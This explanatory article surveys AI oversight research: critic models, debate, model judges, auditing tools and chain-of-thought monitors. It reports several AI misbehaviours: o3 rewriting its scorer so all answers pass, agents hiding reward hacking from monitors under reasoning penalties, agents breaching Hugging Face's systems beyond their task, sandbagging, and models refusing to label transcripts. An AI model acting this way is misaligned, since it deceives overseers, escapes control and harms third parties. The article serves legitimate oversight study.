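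Those figures could also mean that labellers accepted bad criticisms. The researchers therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and asked the writers to check what other labellers had found.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

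Labellers with help made more criticisms of every kind, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, though the share of criticisms that were invalid barely changed. These labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of summaries, even of their own, which were harder to fault. But the models' ability to explain flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to tell which summaries were flawed. This gap matters because a rater can check a flaw that the model describes but has to take an unexplained low score on trust.

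### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family, which they called CriticGPT:

1. Contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
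2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code, and the contractors ranked them.
3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT trained against it.

A contractor who has planted a bug in code can tell whether a critique catches it. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when the code was unaltered, and critics trained only on rankings from unaltered code did much worse.

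Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the bug had occurred naturally. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know the code libraries involved.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged that files in another folder whose name started the same way would also pass the check.

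Critics also invent bugs. The more comments a critique contains, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of comments}$$

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. Adding a λ of 0.1 per comment gives totals of 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. Raising λ to 0.3 gives totals of 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one ranks higher. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of λ would produce the best training data.

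A person can remove some of a model's false comments. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Their critiques still had more of these problems than those of contractors who worked alone.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it flagged a problem, a contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they lowered only 6% of the ratings as much. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

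McAleese and colleagues did not test whether catching more bugs leads to a better policy. They warn that critics can help remove some human biases but may introduce new ones, and that consistent new biases in the labels could make training worse. Their code samples were short, whereas coding agents now change many files at once, so the 2024 error rates are a poor guide to those of current critics.

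### Debates with a model as judge

A critique gives the rater one side of the case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models argue for different answers while a judge decides between them. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not find the answer alone could still tell which model was right.

Testing oversight methods with people is slow, so researchers also use a weaker model as the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used both human and model judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a short story and could quote from it. The judge had not read the story and had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about it.

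| Judge | Correct without a debate | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

Without the debate, the model could only guess. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging, because persuasive debaters might have made wrong answers more convincing as well.

However, the judges in this experiment lacked information that a quotation from the story can supply. A person overseeing a very capable model may have all the information and still be unable to follow the argument. McAleese and colleagues call the experiment a toy setting, though a valuable one for early research.

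Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) looked at a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. On questions about a text that only the debaters could read, the judge again did better with debate than when answering alone. On mathematics, coding, science and logic questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed, probably because a judge can recognise a relevant quotation more easily than a subtle mistake in a calculation.

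Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that researchers assign to it, right or wrong. When the assigned answer is wrong, there is no opponent to point out the error. Consultancy is a fair comparison if the real alternative is a chatbot arguing unopposed, but a developer could also have the judge answer without any arguments.

A weak model is a useful stand-in for a human judge because researchers can run thousands of debates on questions with known answers and choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters. The story experiment gives some reason to expect similar results from people, since debate raised the accuracy of both model and human judges by 28 points. But people were 12 points more accurate than the model both with and without debate, so a model's score is not an estimate of a person's.

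Models and people also make different mistakes. In the AlpacaFarm experiments of 2023, GPT-4's judgments were too consistent to reproduce what happens when a chatbot trains on human preferences. A debater trained against a model judge could learn tricks that work only on that judge, as policies have done with automatic verifiers. A debate might also fail because a weak model judge can't follow an argument that a person would understand. Researchers can therefore use model judges to choose which methods to test with people, but they still need to run those tests.

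### Judges in safety training and audits

Once reasoning models appeared, developers began to give judges longer documents to apply. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI describes training a model to reason about the company's written safety policies. The model first answers prompts that include the relevant policy, and a judge that also has the policy selects the good answers. OpenAI then trains the model on those answers and the reasoning behind them, with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn the policy's content. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward.

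OpenAI's judge checks an answer against a detailed policy, whereas Constitutional AI used short principles to compare two answers. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI hid the trained model's reasoning from the judge to avoid rewarding the model for writing thoughts that look good but are deceptive.

Judges also made it practical to test models in long, varied conversations. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an office assistant that discovers fraud. An auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge then reads the whole conversation and scores it for qualities such as deception and flattery, and the researcher reads the most worrying cases. Anthropic had already used an earlier version for the system cards (the reports it publishes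 with new models) of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Reading the transcripts matters because a score may not mean what its label suggests. In Anthropic's tests, some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as a company putting sugar in sweets, as wrongdoing. A researcher who saw only a high score for whistleblowing might conclude that the model has strong principles, when it failed to recognize that the conduct was harmless.

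Developers now combine audits with other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. It also raises the concern that models may recognise a test. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, a judge can score every conversation correctly and still give a false picture of how the model behaves in use.

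Judges can also look for failures in real conversations. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to interpret users' reactions, on the theory that people respond differently when an answer has not helped them, even if they don't realise it. They might, for example, rephrase the question and ask it again. This method can reveal problems that no test designer thought of, but it may miss wrong answers that satisfy users.

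### Judges that read a model's reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought gives a judge a written account of what the model is trying to do, which earlier evaluators lacked. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second model monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini and similar agents as they worked on coding tasks. The monitor could catch far more reward hacking this way than by reading only the agents' actions and outputs. GPT-4o was an effective monitor even though it was weaker than o3-mini.

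A weak judge can catch cheating because it doesn't have to solve the task itself. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives an example from a test in which o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. o3 edited the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct". Someone reading only the code would have had to work out what the edit did.

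Developers now rely heavily on such judges, which they call monitors. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, AI monitors are the main form of oversight for the agents that developers run internally. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's own system as a series of layers:

| Layer | What does the checking |
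|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations |
| 1 | A model that reviews the agent's work |
| 2 | An agent that investigates |
| 3 | A further automated investigation |
| Response | People |

By October 2026, the system covered every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is doing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they write in their reasoning. A model that can't control its reasoning when asked to will probably also have trouble keeping a plan out of it.

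That reassurance may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

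Models also differ widely in how much control they have over their reasoning. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Penalties that hide the evidence

Baker and colleagues trained agents with a reward that included a judge's verdict, penalising them when their reasoning showed a plan to cheat. A small amount of this training made the agents behave better. With more of it, they still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning.

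The penalty applies to text that reveals cheating. A policy can avoid it by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If cheating still earns a higher task reward, training favours the second option.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the same effect, which Google found by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. In the passage that Cheng quotes, the use of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61% during training, but solution features that usually accompany reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

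Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the figures would then be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

The model was cheating more, but a monitor that caught only the hacks the model mentioned would show a 10% improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would show a much larger one. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. The evidence comes from one small run, but it is consistent with the earlier experiments.

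Even when the monitor is not part of the reward, a developer who discards every version it flags and retrains until one passes still selects for models that the monitor does not flag. This selection is much weaker than a reward applied at every step, but it makes the final version's clean record less convincing than a clean record on the first attempt.

Economists have studied a similar problem with inspections. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) argue that stricter audits make the remaining violations better hidden. In their model, rare audits with severe penalties can deter every kind of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will happen. If agents can erase the evidence, developers have to either make cheating less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping,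 or make concealment harder.

They apply this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and did further damage by attacking other systems to find a way around it. OpenAI's grader made no such check.

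### The case for and against relying on model judges

The strongest reason to use model judges is the volume of text to review. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read them all. METR's small team used AI agents instead and, according to Hall and Thompson, spent roughly $400,000 on them.

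Model judges are fairly accurate. Hall and Thompson tested five models on transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). The sandbagging figure is less informative because researchers had typically told a model to fail on purpose and then deleted that instruction from its reasoning.

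At scale, a 5% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for reviewers. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of alarms would be correct. As in product monitoring, that share would be lower if misconduct were rarer.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate can allow for known error rates. If an auditor flags a share $q$ of all transcripts, catches a share $r$ of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the true share of bad transcripts is

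$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

If an auditor flags $q$ = 8% of transcripts, catches $r$ = 98% of the bad ones and wrongly flags $f$ = 5% of the good ones, about 3.2% of transcripts are bad. This calculation doesn't require knowing which flags are correct, but it does require accurate error rates. If the auditor's false-alarm rate on these transcripts were 6% instead of 5%, the answer would be 2.2%.

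The case against relying on model judges is that the behaviour they are judging may influence their errors. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it used in the investigation, often "uncritically" adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An agent that explains its misconduct persuasively could therefore mislead the judge. METR also said that its methods would not have been reliable if the analysis agents had been deceptive.

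Developers often build monitors from their own models, so a monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it watches. It may also favour related models, as judges of ordinary answers sometimes do, but Hall and Thompson have not yet tested whether this happens. Using another company's model would reduce the risk, but it may not always be possible. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, although they might have done so with a different prompt.

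OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are a limited test because they include only misconduct that somebody has already noticed. Audits can find what the monitors missed, provided they include traffic that no monitor flagged.

Outsiders still have to trust the developer's account of these checks. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims, including that monitors cover all internal uses of the company's agents, would detect an agent acting against the company, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.
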